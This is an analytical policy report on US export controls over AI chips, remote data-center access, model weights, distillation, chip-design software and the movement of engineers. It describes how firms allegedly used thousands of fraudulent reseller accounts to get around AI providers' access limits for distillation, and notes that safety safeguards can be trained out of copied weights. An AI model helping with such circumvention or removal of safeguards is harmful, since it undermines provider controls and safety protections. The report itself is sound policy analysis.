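The scores come from the National Law Review and are correct. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying 4,500 by the 8-bit length gives 36,000. Since 757 H200s total 11.98 million and 758 total just over 12 million, BIS may have started from a number of H100s and rounded. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 cabinets fall below the limit, and adding a fifth exceeds it.

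The limit of 757 H200s is small compared with the clusters that train leading models. It is less than half a percent of the roughly 200,000 Nvidia chips that xAI's Memphis cluster had in 2025, and the largest clusters have grown since. A training run of 10^26 operations on 757 H200s would take about two years at the chips' theoretical peak and about five years at a more realistic 40 percent of that, and the model would be far out of date by the time it was finished.

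A company can still train a large model with 757 H200s. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so a company renting just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was the strongest open model at the time and came close to the leading closed ones. The rule would have slowed DeepSeek's 2024 work but not prevented it. The same chips are also more than enough to adapt a finished model or run experiments.

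WilmerHale calls the limit notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice as much. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the old allowance covered what a customer could own, while the new limit covers what Chinese customers can use at a site. BIS guidance in May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, and 758 H200s draw roughly one megawatt. If the aim is only to prevent frontier training, BIS could have set the limit ten times higher. A low limit makes more sense if the agency also worries about military laboratories, or about customers who combine many small rentals.

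### The reading of "for an entity"

BIS also used the new rule to reinterpret an old one. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send covered chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Most companies took this to cover only chips that a Chinese-headquartered company would own or receive. But in the introduction to the November rule, BIS wrote that the requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to such deliveries, as quoted by Holland & Knight. BIS says it also covers chips that a Chinese company buys through someone else, and chips in a data center where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power.

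This second test depends on the tenant's share of the data center, regardless of how much computing power it rents. Suppose a small data center has 200 H200s and rents 120 of them to a company from Hangzhou. The rental is 1.9 million TPP, far below the new limit, but it takes up 60 percent of the site. On BIS's reading, whoever supplied the chips for that purpose needed a license, and would have needed one in 2024 too. BIS advised companies in this position to disclose their violations.

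The National Law Review likens the announcement to discovering something that had been there all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centers "contestable", and the agency's earlier statements count against those claims. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS said that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity. In October 2023, in the same rule that contained the words "for an entity", it asked the public how it should deal with cloud customers, which would be odd if it had just restricted serving them.

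BIS still has an argument for its reading. A building that an operator fills with chips for one Chinese tenant is "for" that tenant in the ordinary sense of the word. The older opinions can be reconciled with the 2023 requirement, though not easily, because the opinions dealt with the service a cloud company provides and the requirement deals with shipping the chips. A court might accept BIS's reading for future shipments but refuse to punish companies for relying on what BIS had told them. Until a court decides, an operator that built for a single Chinese customer must choose between disclosing conduct that may have been lawful and staying silent about what BIS calls a violation.

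The new requirement also gives the same phrase its own broad meaning. It covers access by a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or supplies that company with models. Otherwise a Chinese developer could pay a Singapore contractor to rent the chips. But the wording could also cover a Singapore startup that trains a model for its own purposes and later licenses it to a bank in Shanghai.

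### Recommender systems

The license requirement for data centers doesn't apply to computing that Chinese companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", which must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products or content. BIS excluded systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software from this exemption. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

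ByteDance and the large Chinese online retailers need enormous numbers of chips to run recommender systems. Much of this work is for customers outside China, and BIS judged that it poses no comparable security threat. But the same chips can train language models. A company could rent 20,000 B200s to rank videos and use them to train a language model at night, when fewer people are watching videos. The data center operator could notice if it checked, because training keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while demand for recommendations rises and falls through the day. The exception depends on someone doing that check. Many recommender systems now also contain language models that read product descriptions, so it may sometimes be hard to decide whether chips are used "exclusively" for recommendations.

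### Licenses for five countries and the UAE

Apart from the rules on who uses a data center, BIS now requires a license to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the customer plans to do with them. BIS wrote that the five countries pose "an unacceptable risk of diversion". When it reviews an application, it will consider the effect on US security, the quality of the country's export controls and the country's cooperation on enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

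This provision affects smuggling at least as much as rental, because a licensing officer now sees an order from a false customer before the servers leave. BIS can add more countries, and it has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing under the EAR. India isn't one of the five countries covered, though C4ADS traced shipments through it to China.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license. Suppliers must instead report each month what they sent to these companies, including the quantity, the chips' TPP, the parties and their ultimate parents, and any further users. Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Singapore without a license, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one and wait. But Amazon would still need a license to rent 1,000 H200s in Singapore to Tencent because, as WilmerHale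 notes, the 12-million limit has no exception for American operators abroad.

For the United Arab Emirates, BIS exempts preapproved entities and will presume approval of license applications. It reviews applications for the five other countries case by case.

### What sellers and data centers must find out

A seller could easily ignore the 12-million limit if it didn't have to ask who uses its chips, so BIS expects it to obtain details of the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to show them to the agency. These checks must cover whether people or companies in China directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS now presumes that the seller has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, and the seller can't proceed without a license until it has resolved the doubt. Previously, missing information was a reason for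 the seller to ask more questions.

The change would have simplified the Megaspeed investigation. Agents could have asked which customers were using the data centers instead of having to trace chips to China or find a hidden Chinese parent company. Megaspeed openly served Chinese clients, and their use alone would have required a license if their share of the computing was above the limit.

Law firms already disagree about how much ownership matters. Most describe the license requirement as applying to customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as also covering companies that people in China own or control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS has broadened "ultimate parent" to include control. The difference would determine whether the requirement covers a Singapore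 company with a Chinese investor who holds 40 percent of the shares and appoints most of the board. The wording on checks depends on location, not citizenship, so a Chinese national who lives in Singapore and owns a company there isn't covered because of citizenship alone.

For a large cloud company, ownership checks extend the work its compliance department already does. A smaller operator with 5,000 chips and 300 customers will have to investigate all 300 to find out which are Chinese-owned, and repeat the check whenever a customer changes owners. An operator with fewer than 758 H200s and no linked sites can't exceed the main limit, but it still has to watch for a Chinese customer that uses more than half of its capacity. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already made screening for unauthorized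 remote access one of the conditions for H200 sales to China.

These disclosures also reduce privacy. Details about the owners of a German company that rents chips in Frankfurt may now pass from the data center to an American server maker, and then to the US government. European law restricts such transfers of personal data, so an operator might be unable to comply with both European and US rules. Sellers would also learn who their customers' customers are, which is commercially valuable. Ownership records can't show whether a seemingly legitimate customer is training a model for someone in China. To find out, an operator would have to question the customer about its business or examine what it is running. Signed declarations combined with billing records would be less intrusive than inspecting the work, and would probably be enough unless the customer was determined to lie.

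Companies determined to lie are harder to catch. A Chinese company can rent chips through a reseller in Dubai that pays on time and hides its client. A BIS officer who visits the data center would find every server in place, because the chips haven't moved. The evidence of who is using them is in contracts, payments and login records, which the operator holds and can falsify. These records also never go through customs, as a smuggler's papers do.

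### What the rule leaves open

The new requirement does not cover data centers inside the United States, because a chip that stays in Virginia is neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country. A Chinese company may therefore rent more computing power in Virginia than in Johor before anyone needs a license. But American investigators can serve a subpoena in Virginia, and the government could order the service to stop. Rhodium's scenario for a more commercial policy would take advantage of this control by steering Chinese demand toward large American cloud companies. Rhodium finds that the American lead in computing power would then shrink from a peak of seven times in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make.

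Chinese companies could also avoid the limits by splitting their rentals. BIS counts the chips available to Chinese companies at each data center or linked group of data centers, so a single company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators. If none of the operators depended on it for more than half of their business, it would have 7,000 chips without triggering either test. It could use them to serve customers or run many separate experiments, but training one large model would be hard because the sites lack the very fast connections that training needs, and connecting them might make them "linked". Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the limit and on how BIS adds up the chips, so these details may change.

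The rule also covers only chips that meet the definitions in the EAR. Nvidia's H20 scores about 2,370 TPP, just short of entry 3A090, so a foreign data center full of H20s would not count toward the 12 million. The H20 is slow at training but has plenty of fast memory, which makes it useful for running finished models. Chips that China makes without American technology could fall outside the EAR, and a Chinese cloud company could install those in Malaysia if it had enough to spare.

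### Would demand go back to smugglers?

A company that can lawfully rent a chip in Johor has less reason to pay a smuggler for one. The National Law Review makes this point about the years before the rule, when selling computing power to China was apparently legal and diverting the hardware was not. If BIS bans such rentals, some customers may turn to smuggling. That would be worse for the United States, because an operator can cut off a renter within minutes, while a smuggled server keeps running undetected for years.

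Evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that the effect would be limited. Renting was openly available in both years, yet by Epoch AI's central estimate 660,000 H100-equivalents still reached China illegally. Many of those buyers evidently wanted to have the chips themselves, perhaps because a military institute can't send its data to a commercial data center in Malaysia. By contrast, big renters such as Alibaba and Tencent have foreign investors and large foreign businesses, and buying thousands of smuggled servers would put both at risk. They can also apply for licensed H200s or buy Chinese chips. Smaller developers have less to lose and are more likely to buy smuggled chips.

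The new licenses from BIS also make smuggling through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand harder, so on paper the two routes are closing together. Rhodium treats closing both as a precondition for any coherent policy, whether Washington wants to sell chips to China or withhold them. The argument about displacement is therefore mainly about staff. The critics will be right if BIS can police data centers only by taking officers off smuggling cases.

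### Responses in Southeast Asia

Singapore's government responded cautiously within hours. Two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and to US officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. They also said that Singapore does not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade other countries' export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. The Straits Times warned that the rule could "snuff out" the region's data center boom and create a two-tier market that favors Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

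Singapore has its own complaint about enforcement. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that Singapore opened its Megaspeed investigation in February 2025 and realized only around June that BIS was also interested in the company, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. In November 2026 she said the investigation was still under way, contradicting Megaspeed's claim that it had ended. The two agencies investigated the same company for about four months without knowing it, which is a poor start to the cooperation BIS will need from such governments to examine rental records in their countries.

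Malaysia has gone further than Singapore. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The power figures would help check whether an operator still has the chips it imported. Ten thousand H200s draw about 13 megawatts when busy, so if an operator had secretly sent half of them to Shenzhen, its power use would be too low for the number of chips it had declared.

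## Do the controls reach AI models and chip-design software?

Chinese developers want chips mainly for the models they can train and run on them, and a trained model is a file. Anyone who obtains that file has the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. A developer who can't get the file can still send the model questions, collect the answers and train another model to imitate them. Software also matters earlier, because engineers need specialized programs to design a chip that could replace Nvidia's.

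US export law controlled model weights from January 2025 to November 2026, but BIS never enforced the control. The law has never restricted using a model's answers to copy it. It does restrict some chip-design software, and one of the main suppliers has pleaded guilty to selling its products to a banned Chinese customer.

### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell only access. The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* says that BIS didn't think any existing model had reached the threshold but expected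 some to reach it soon.

Sending these weights abroad required a license, and BIS would presume denial for most destinations. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could use a license exception to send the weights to any country not under embargo if they stored them securely. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR, so it could have applied to a model that a local company trained in Malaysia.

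The storage conditions in the rule's text (BIS (2025)) were unusually specific. An operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole file within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, the speed that triggers this condition is:

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63 kilobytes per second

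An ordinary home internet connection is many times faster, so the condition would have applied to almost any commercial service.

BIS exempted published weights, following the EAR's general principle that information anyone can obtain is not controlled. Once a file is on a public website, a license requirement can't keep it from users in China. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, measuring power by the number of training operations. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed American model trained with fewer would have become exempt.

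The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer that used 10^24 operations to copy a leading model's abilities would have stayed far below the threshold, however good the copy was.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had legally issued a rule when it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect after GAO's decision in May 2026, so companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November BIS removed 4E091 and the related rule on foreign-trained weights but kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips, as Morrison Foerster notes. In the same document, BIS listed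 "algorithmic theft" among the activities that advanced models could support in the wrong hands.

Stealing model weights is still a crime. A hacker or dishonest employee can be charged under the Economic Espionage Act for taking trade secrets, and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for breaking into a computer. An export license requirement would be unlikely to deter a spy who is already willing to risk those charges.

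The removal matters more for transfers the owner chooses to make. An American developer can now put its best closed model in a foreign data center without an export license for the weights or meeting BIS's storage conditions. It could probably even license the weights to a Chinese company, unless the company was on the Entity List or the developer knew of a prohibited use, such as weapons work. Few developers would hand their most valuable asset to a competitor, so the greater danger is that a copy kept abroad will be badly guarded.

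### Models that anyone can download

Meta, OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some of their models. A Chinese developer can download these open-weight models, retrain them and build products on them without breaking any export rule. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for intelligence work. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the license in China.

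BIS could try to require a license before an American company publishes the weights of a powerful model. Such a rule would raise free-speech objections and hurt the many universities and small companies that depend on open models. It would also limit China less than it seems to, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three of China's leading AI developers, publish models of their own. Chinese users would lose access to future American releases but keep everything already published.

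Publication also makes copying harder to undo. If a company copies a closed American model and publishes the result, anyone can download it, including people in countries where the original isn't sold. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The company could add its own safeguards, but anyone who has the weights can train them away.

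### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the same answers more likely. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, and the student can have a completely different design.

Answers that include the reasoning are the most useful, because the student model can then imitate each step as well as the conclusion. A developer can also use the teacher model to write practice problems or grade the student's attempts. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

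A rough calculation shows why distillation needs so little computing power. Training takes about six operations for each weight in use and each token, a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Suppose DeepSeek then trained V3 on 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens in all:

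6 × 37 billion × 32 billion ≈ 7 × 10^21 operations

The extra training needs about one 460th of the computation of the original training. The original took roughly two months on 2,048 H800 chips, so at the same speed the extra training would take about three hours. A developer would in practice train on the answers several times and make some false starts, and answers to long coding tasks can run well past 2,000 tokens. Even with ten times the computation, the job would take little more than a day. Most of the computation for producing the answers runs on the American company's own chips.

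But distillation doesn't replace the initial training. A model must already be highly capable to gain much from training on 16 million answers, so the developer still needs a strong base model, either its own or a published one.

### The accusations in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude by exchanging more than 16 million messages and answers with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

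| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically "safe" replies |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordination of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. This is its own policy, so Anthropic has to enforce it itself. According to Anthropic, the developers got around it through resellers that spread their requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

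Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It published its conclusions without the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in the matter as a competitor of these companies and a supporter of chip controls. There are also no grounds in the numbers for suspecting all three companies equally, since MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. A large laboratory could plausibly send 150,000 prompts just to compare Claude with its own models, though Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which is more useful for training than for testing.

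Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told the House China committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used disguised routes to get around its access limits. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini model, but didn't say who was behind it. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the government would share what it knew with US companies. Members of Congress have proposed penalties for the companies responsible.

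The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the White House's accusation. DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. This makes distillation harder to prove, because a model can pick up traits of a competitor's model from the public internet.

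### How much ability a copy gains

Experiments confirm that distillation works, but the gains depend heavily on the student model and the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on mathematical answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on a test of school-level word problems rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, compared with about 3 percent after training on the questions and final answers alone. On a harder test, it scored 11 percent after training on final answers alone and 16 percent after training on answers from the best of the three teacher models.

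The jump on the easier test exaggerates what the student learned. The untrained model scored below 1 percent, which suggests that it wasn't answering in the expected form, and Meta's own tuned version of the same model gets about 78 percent. The result on the harder test is probably a better guide to what a weak student can absorb. Summaries of the teacher's reasoning still helped the student, though less than the full reasoning did, so a company that hides its model's full reasoning slows copying but doesn't stop it.

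DeepSeek's original R1 paper, from January 2025, provides the strongest public evidence for a larger student. It describes training an open model with 32 billion weights on answers from R1, using a set of about 800,000 examples. The student solved 73 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by large-scale trial and error, at much greater expense, it solved only 47 percent. Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly collected several times as many exchanges from Claude as DeepSeek used in this experiment, so the volumes Anthropic describes are easily large enough to matter.

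*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes distillation as a way for organizations without large clusters to build models with competitive reasoning. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more cautious, noting that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much recent progress. Anthropic's account weakens the second point because it describes the Chinese companies using Claude to create practice tasks and grade answers, both of which reinforcement learning needs.

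Nobody outside these companies can say how much of a particular Chinese model's ability came from Claude or GPT. A good estimate would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the company that collected them could do that.

### Whether the law covers a model's answers

The EAR does cover some information sent over the internet. If a model gives a user in China detailed instructions for making a controlled machine part, the answer could count as an export of controlled technology. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that today's leading models can probably generate such information, and that they fit badly under export rules designed for fixed information passing between known parties.

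Distillation mostly involves harmless answers, such as a corrected program or a solved equation. None of these is controlled technology, even if millions of them together can teach a student model valuable skills. BIS's old guidance on cloud services supports the same conclusion. If renting out computing power doesn't send the user a controlled item, using that power to answer the user's questions doesn't obviously send one either. Even under the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest control BIS has written, providing access to models through an online interface was "not prohibited" for operators of approved data centers.

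The November 2026 rule on remote access does little to stop distillation, because it doesn't cover servers in the United States, and distillers can get their answers from those. BIS could add DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax to the Entity List, which would restrict what they can buy. But a listing wouldn't clearly forbid an American company from answering their questions, and their resellers use false names anyway.

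Whether copying breaks other laws depends mainly on how the copier got access, as *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) emphasizes. Breach of contract is the simplest claim, because the leading AI companies' terms generally prohibit using outputs to train competing models. A company can close the account and sue, but it would have to prove who was behind a reseller's account and then collect damages from a company in China.

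Copyright is a weak basis for a claim because US law protects only works with a human author, which excludes most of what a model writes by itself.

Lawyers disagree most about trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks that distillation as the laboratories describe it is "very unlikely" to support a successful claim. US law lets people study a product to learn how it works, and a company that sells answers to the public can't easily call them secret. Another article on Mondaq presents the opposing theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, which its owner offers only through controlled access. This theory has some appeal when the copier lied about its identity, because US law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A court would still have to accept that someone can take a secret by asking for millions of answers that the owner was willing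 to sell.

The false accounts could also support a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. LawAI says that breaking a website's terms doesn't normally violate that law, so prosecutors would have to show that the copier used fake credentials or otherwise got around a real barrier. Anthropic's evidence of 24,000 fraudulent accounts may therefore matter more in court than its count of exchanges.

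### Chip-design software

A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, too many to arrange by hand. Engineers write code describing what the chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns it into circuits, places them on the silicon and checks that signals arrive on time. EDA suppliers also sell hardware that imitates an unfinished chip, so engineers can test the design before paying a factory to make it. Three companies dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence in California, and Siemens EDA, the American-based design business of the German group Siemens.

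Since August 2022, BIS has required a license to send China software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure used in the most advanced factories. In December 2024, it also restricted other design software when the seller knows the customer will use it for an advanced chip made in China. Chinese companies that are not on the Entity List can still lawfully buy many other tools.

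In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by selling design tools to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. The university was one of the supercomputer developers that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary still supplied it dozens of times over the following years, with the customer named as Central South CAD Center. Employees in China knew who the customer was, hid it from compliance staff, and told colleagues to avoid the university's name in English. Cadence also transferred design technology without a license to Phytium, a chip company closely linked to the university.

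In the plea agreement, Cadence accepted nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and three years of probation. It also owed BIS the $95 million civil penalty, but the agencies credited some payments against each other, so the total came to a little over $140 million.

Design software can cross a border without passing through customs, but it leaves more evidence than distillation does because the customer needs license keys, updates and technical help for years. Cadence also installed hardware at the university. This work left records in Cadence's files, but the sales continued for more than five years because the people who understood the records were hiding the customer's identity.

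In late May 2025, two months before the plea, BIS tried a much broader restriction. It sent letters to the three main suppliers requiring licenses for design software going to any customer in China. Such letters let BIS impose requirements on individual companies without publishing a rule. China provided about 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue in 2024 and 12 percent of Cadence's, so the suppliers could have lost substantial revenue.

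BIS withdrew the requirement on July 2 as part of a trade arrangement in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare earth exports. The requirement had been in force for about six weeks, which was too short to test what a lasting ban would do. Chinese engineers could generally keep using the software they already had, at least until their licenses expired, and Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean had a new argument for persuading customers to switch. The reversal also showed Beijing that Washington would give up this control in a trade deal, which gives Chinese companies a reason to prepare for the next ban while they can still buy American tools.

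### Whether copying defeats the chip controls

Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, even though the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 14 percent, according to Just Security. It cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come so close with so much less computing power. If a company can copy a leading model's abilities within months, with a few hours of training, keeping chips from it may achieve little.

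Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. This is only partly convincing, since a company with a few hundred H800s could easily train on 16 million answers. The chips matter much more before and after that step, when the company trains the base model, improves it through reinforcement learning and runs it for customers.

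The clearest limit is the number of chips needed to run a model, whether a company trained it, copied it or stole the weights. If a server with eight H200s could run 100 AI agents at once, a company that wanted 100,000 agents working on software or research would need 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips. A company that relies on copying also stays behind the model it learns from, and can't copy a model that an American laboratory uses only internally. DeepSeek similarly wrote in its R1 paper that distillation is economical but that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

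Copying weakens the chip controls most for users who need a good model but don't need to run it often. A weapons laboratory may need only a few dozen servers and a seven-month-old copy, while a company that hopes to overtake OpenAI or serve hundreds of millions of people still needs a great many chips.

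## Do the controls reach people and know-how?

Engineers who leave an American chip company keep what they have learned. The deemed export rule limits what foreign staff may see while they work in the United States, a 2022 rule limits what Americans may do for advanced Chinese chip factories, and criminal law punishes trade secret theft. None of these laws generally forbids engineers from using their skill and experience in a new job.

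### Showing technology to foreign staff

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A release can be a conversation or a look at equipment that reveals how it works, according to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). A company may therefore need a license to let a Chinese engineer, but not a British one, sit in on a design review.

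The company doesn't need a license to hire the engineer, because the EAR does not regulate employment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* explain. The FAQs also say that working side by side is the most effective way to pass on design know-how. The deemed export rule exempts permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status. It also exempts published information and "fundamental research", which is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A Chinese student can therefore freely learn a new training method from a conference paper. The EAR has no general entry for such methods, even when a company keeps them secret.

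Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa designs AI chips in California. Emailing her designs to Shenzhen would require a license. Under the main 2022 chip controls, her employer can show her the same designs without one, because those controls exclude deemed exports (releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the US). Employers did need a license for staff from Iran, North Korea and Syria because of separate anti-terrorism controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023). Older controls on other chip technology can still apply to Chinese staff. Holland & Knight's list of significant changes in the November 2026 rule includes no change to the deemed-export exclusion.

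BIS had added to these exemptions in September 2024. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, explains that to avoid disrupting research, BIS excluded deemed exports of technology for certain etching machines and created a general license, with annual reporting, for some other technology.

A company that needs an individual license must apply separately for each person. It submits the person's passport, visa, and full résumé, with any gaps explained, and a plan for keeping the licensed technology from foreign staff who aren't authorized to see it. BIS's policy is to approve the application unless it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The employer then reports once a year on the employee's visa and job. If the employee leaves, the employer reports the departure and, if known, the new employer, and the reporting ends. The former employee has promised in writing not to pass on the licensed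 technology without authorization, but BIS has no routine way to check whether they keep that promise.

BIS also accepts that it can't take knowledge back. Its 2023 guidance says that people who lawfully received technology before a new control took effect need no new license for what they already know.

### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The engineer in California is already a "US person" under the 2022 rule, because the term covers anyone in the United States. If she is on a work visa, she stops being a US person when she leaves the country, but if she gets a green card, she remains one in Shanghai for as long as she keeps her permanent residence. The term also covers US citizens wherever they live, and American companies, including their foreign branches.

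US persons need a license to deliver equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, to authorize such deliveries, or to service the equipment there. They need one even if the equipment is entirely foreign and outside the EAR, or if the person doesn't know whether the factory is advanced enough to be covered. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) concludes that the rule prohibits virtually any direct support for servicing. Clerical staff who only arrange shipping or prepare financial documents are generally exempt.

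BIS treats each building as a separate factory, so an American could lawfully repair foreign equipment in a building that makes older 28-nanometer chips but would need a license to do the same work next door, where the company makes 14-nanometer chips.

The activities BIS listed in January 2023 all involve supplying or servicing factories, so they don't include designing an AI chip in a Shanghai office. An engineer could probably take a design job there without a license if she brought no controlled technology with her and did no work covered by other rules, such as those on weapons and military intelligence.

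The rule immediately affected the people it did cover. In October 2022 The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory-chip maker, had asked American staff in core technical jobs to leave. Such employees are fairly easy to identify, and they have a lot to lose by breaking US law.

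In October 2023 BIS adjusted the limits so that Americans could still work for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The limits generally don't apply to Taiwanese or South Korean engineers who work in China and have no American citizenship or green card, so a Chinese factory can replace some of its American staff with them.

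### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The Economic Espionage Act covers two crimes. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organization working for one.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he spent almost a year copying confidential files to his personal cloud account. The files described Google's own AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document said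 the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said he had an intern scan his Google badge while he was in China so he would appear to be at work.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He let the trade-secret convictions stand.

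The dates help explain why the espionage charges failed. The judge was ruling on what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when the evidence linked him mainly to private companies. Prosecutors had strong evidence that he wanted to help build China's computing infrastructure, but it came from a later application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he stated that aim. He applied in late 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

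On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge said this did not fully reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing his conviction.

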